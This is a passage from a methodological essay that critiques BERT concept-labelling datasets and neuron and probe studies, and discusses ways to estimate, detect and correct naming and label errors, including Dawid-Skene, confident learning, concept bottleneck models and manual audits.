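(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with p = 0.871, n = 279 and z = 1.96. This gives 82.7% to 90.5%. It's slightly wider than the range of 84% to 90% for BERT's 1,000 clusters because it treats the 279 as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar clusters. Using the number of tokens as n would give 87.0% to 87.2%, which is far too precise. Neither interval allows for lenient annotators, and a meaningful cluster can still have a wrong name.

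A study of a single concept depends on just one name, so it doesn't benefit from the other names being right.

### 19 neurons for Muslim names and 74 for persons

Dalvi and colleagues demonstrate BCN with a study of this kind. They looked for the smallest set of neurons (positions in BERT's vectors) from which a classifier can recognize a concept. Their method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, trains a linear classifier and ranks the neurons by their weights. The classifier needed 19 neurons for the label "Muslim names" and 74 for "person", a category from a semantic tagging dataset. They conclude that BCN lets researchers find neurons specialized in very specific aspects of language, though they call the experiment preliminary.

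The two tasks differ in more than how specific the concept is:

| | Muslim names | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Source | BCN | Semantic tagging dataset |
| Size | 2,748 tokens | Training set of 36,928 sentences, all tags |
| Variety | 106 word types | Not reported |
| Negative examples | 2,748, chosen at random | Not described; the dataset has 72 other tags |
| Split | Random, 80% for training | The dataset's standard split |

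The 106 names occur 26 times each on average, so a random split puts nearly every name in both the training and test data. The classifier can do well by memorizing a short list of words. The person category probably has far more varied names, and its standard test set probably contains many that the classifier never saw in training.

The negative examples probably make the task easier as well. If they come from all of BCN, only about 6% are names of other people, judging by the published entries. The rest include adverbs, numbers and dots, so a few neurons that respond to names in general could distinguish most of the negative examples from the positive ones. A classifier for "person" has to separate people from places and organizations, which are also capitalized names.

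BCN's confidence threshold has probably also removed many borderline names that would have required more neurons.

All of these differences would lower the number of neurons for Muslim names. Together they could explain the whole gap between 19 and 74, but only a new experiment could show whether they do. A fairer comparison would use the same number of tokens and word types for both concepts, test on unseen words, and use other people's names as the negatives for Muslim names. It should also report how many randomly chosen neurons each task needs. When Huang and colleagues combined 16 neurons, random ones did almost as well as selected ones.

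*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two more general problems. Studies often use the same classifier to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, which confuses the quality of the classifier with that of the ranking. Also, the neurons that contain information about a property are not necessarily the ones the model uses. So even if 19 neurons are enough to recognize these names, BERT may not rely on them.

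The study also can't show whether "Muslim names" is the right label, because the result would still be 19 neurons if the 2,748 tokens were labeled "Arabic names". Dalvi and colleagues describe the name "Musa" as belonging to a cluster for the Arab region, and BCN has a separate label for Arab origin.

### Probes that recover their own clusters

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Mousi and colleagues trained probes for clusters that ChatGPT had named, and the first version of their paper lists 17 such probes for BERT. Their accuracy on test data was between 0.94 and 1.00. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has learned concepts such as "Spanish male names".

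But the clusters come from BERT's activations. If tokens were spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, k-means with two clusters would still split them at about 5. A probe trained on the result could learn that border with close to 100% accuracy, even though the data contains no natural groups.

One reply is that researchers can test for this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Like the random tags that Bondielli and colleagues used, they show how well a probe can do by memorizing words alone. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

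selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) recommends probes with high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task. Mousi and colleagues report selectivity, from which the control accuracy follows:

| Name of the cluster | Accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
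| Female names and titles | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Spanish male names | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Islamic Terminology | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Names of people and places in the Middle East | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The probes consistently do better on the real tasks than on the random ones, so they do more than memorize. But with random labels they are still right 79% of the time on average, while guessing would give 50% if the two labels are equally common. As with BCN's classifier, holding out all occurrences of a word would be a stricter test.

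These tests detect memorization well, but not circularity. In the example of the evenly spread tokens, the probe also classifies new words correctly, because their position on the line determines their cluster. It would fail the control task, so its selectivity would be high.

To avoid this circularity, people could label Spanish male names in new text without knowing the clusters, and researchers could then test whether the probe finds those names. As a second control, researchers could generate random vectors with the same overall spread as BERT's but without any groups, then cluster them and train probes in the same way. If these probes also reached 0.97, researchers could infer little about BERT from the original accuracy.

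A similar problem affects Mousi and colleagues' study of neurons, which used a BERT model with extra training in part-of-speech tagging. They ranked neurons by how much their average activation for a concept differs from that for random words:

score = average for the concept − average for random words

On average, 3.6 of the ten highest-ranked neurons for adverbs in general are also among the ten highest-ranked for a specific kind of adverb, across 17 kinds. If the ranking covers one layer's 768 neurons, chance would give an overlap of only about 0.13. But the general category contains all the specific ones, so its average is partly made up of theirs, which builds in some overlap. Leaving each kind of adverb out of the general category before comparing the two would remove this built-in overlap.

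### Estimating each annotator's errors

Researchers can reduce naming errors before they spread by combining the annotators' answers more carefully. Dawid and Skene proposed a model for this in 1979. It starts from a rough guess, then alternately improves its estimates of each annotator's error rates and of the correct answers.

Suppose 80% of clusters are meaningful. Annotators A and B are lenient: each accepts 95% of the meaningful clusters but also 60% of the meaningless ones. Annotator C accepts 90% of the meaningful clusters and only 10% of the meaningless ones. For one cluster, A and B answer yes and C answers no. The model compares two products:

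meaningful: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0722

meaningless: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0648

The probability that the cluster is meaningful is 0.0722 / (0.0722 + 0.0648), or 53%. A majority vote would simply have accepted it.

The model then updates the error rates. Say the probabilities of being meaningless add up to 22 over all the clusters, and to 15.4 over those that A accepted. The estimated share of meaningless clusters that A accepts is now 15.4 / 22 = 70%, up from 60%. If the other rates stay the same, the probability that the cluster is meaningful falls to 49%, so it is now narrowly classified as meaningless. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

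Like a majority vote, the basic model relies on annotators making their mistakes independently, which BCN's annotators may not have done. For BCN's names, a table of how often an annotator gives each of the 174 labels for each correct label would have 30,276 cells, and there are only 279 clusters from which to estimate them. The model is therefore better suited to the yes/no question than to the names, unless researchers merge the labels into a few broad groups.

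### Searching for suspicious labels

*Confident learning*, by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), describes a method for finding wrong labels in a labelled dataset. A classifier estimates the probability of each label for each item, without having trained on that item. For each label, the method averages these probabilities over the items that have that label. It flags an item as suspicious if the item's probability for a different label is at least that label's average.

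For example, suppose the classifier gives tokens labelled "money" an average probability of 0.7 for that label. If it gives a "2.4" labelled "percentage" a probability of 0.75 for "money", the method flags the token as a likely sum of money because 0.75 is above that average.

This method could find many of BCN's assignment errors, but it would miss most naming errors. If every bird in a cluster has the label "land animal", the classifier learns that birds are land animals and does not flag them. It could flag the error only if enough similar birds had a different label.

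*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) tested methods for finding wrong labels in data such as satellite images. The methods found most of the errors, with medium to high precision, and removing those errors improved later classification. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the gain was visible but not large. In the noisiest data, where 70% were wrong, a significant share of errors remained after cleaning. These results are encouraging for assignment errors, but they don't show that the methods can find a cluster whose tokens all have the same wrong name.

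### Training with noisy concept labels

Some training methods can also reduce the damage from wrong labels. Much of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then use only those concepts to make the final prediction. For example, a model might predict a bird's tail shape and body colour, then use those predictions to identify its species.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped a share of the concept labels in the training data. The figures below are for a dataset of 200 bird species and 112 concepts. The last column is for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for model weights where small changes do little harm.

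| Flipped concept labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 54.2% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

A modest fall in concept accuracy ruins the final prediction because the prediction for each bird depends on many concepts. At 96.5% concept accuracy, the model gets about 4 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, and at 85.4% it gets about 16 wrong. The errors are also uneven. With 40% noise, about a quarter of the concepts average only 40% accuracy, while the rest stay near 99%. The damage depends heavily on the task. On a second dataset, of animals, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%.

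SAM improves accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels and by 3.9 with 20% noise, so it seems to improve training in general rather than specifically address wrong labels. Correcting the model's least certain concepts by hand helps more. With 20% noise, ten corrections per bird raise accuracy from 50.4% to 82.0% without SAM and to 85.1% with it. But this requires someone who knows the right answers, and with 40% noise, even correcting every concept brings accuracy only to 53.1%.

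*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the training objective instead and reports good resistance to label errors when 10% to 40% of the concept labels are wrong, again through random flips. Park and colleagues also tried noise that affects a bird's concepts only when its species label is wrong, but they describe this as still relatively simple. Neither kind of noise resembles a wrong name for a whole cluster.

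The label errors in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) are more realistic because they come from ChatGPT. The task was to predict restaurant ratings from reviews, using concepts such as food and service. Tan and colleagues added reviews labelled by ChatGPT to a set labelled by humans. In one version, they also blended pairs of examples. For example, mixing 70% of a review labelled 1 for a concept with 30% of a review labelled 0 gives an artificial example labelled 0.7.

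| Model | Measure | Human labels | ChatGPT's labels added | Added and blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Concepts | 93.7% | 89.6% | 94.4% |
| BERT | Ratings | 67.3% | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa | Concepts | 96.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ratings | 71.0% | 69.9% | 72.9% |

Adding the labels directly lowered concept accuracy by four to five points, but blending the examples raised it above its original level. The extra reviews may account for some of the improvement over human labels alone, but the last two columns use the same reviews, so the difference between them is better evidence for blending. On a set of film reviews with only 100 human-labelled examples, adding ChatGPT's labels helped even without blending. For a dataset like BCN, this approach would need independent human labels for tokens in the misnamed clusters, because blending examples that all have the same wrong name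 can't correct it.

### Auditing the names

A naming error affects a whole cluster, so the most direct way to find these errors is to check the names cluster by cluster. An auditor could pick clusters at random, read sentences containing tokens from each, and decide whether the name fits. The auditor should also check some tokens from outside the cluster, because a name that fits those too may be too broad.

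If 5 of 50 randomly chosen names were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate across all names would be roughly 4% to 21%. That range is wide, but BCN has only about 200 entries, so checking every name at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours and remove the sampling error. With less time, an auditor could start with the 24 largest entries, which cover half the tokens, though the error rate among these may not apply to the smaller ones.

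A random sample of 400 tokens would be enough to estimate BCN's overall accuracy, but it has to be drawn from the whole dataset. Checking 100 tokens from each of four entries would take the same work but test only four names.

Naming errors are also easy to fix once found. Renaming one entry corrects about 5,000 tokens on average, while fixing assignment errors requires correcting tokens one by one or retraining the classifier.
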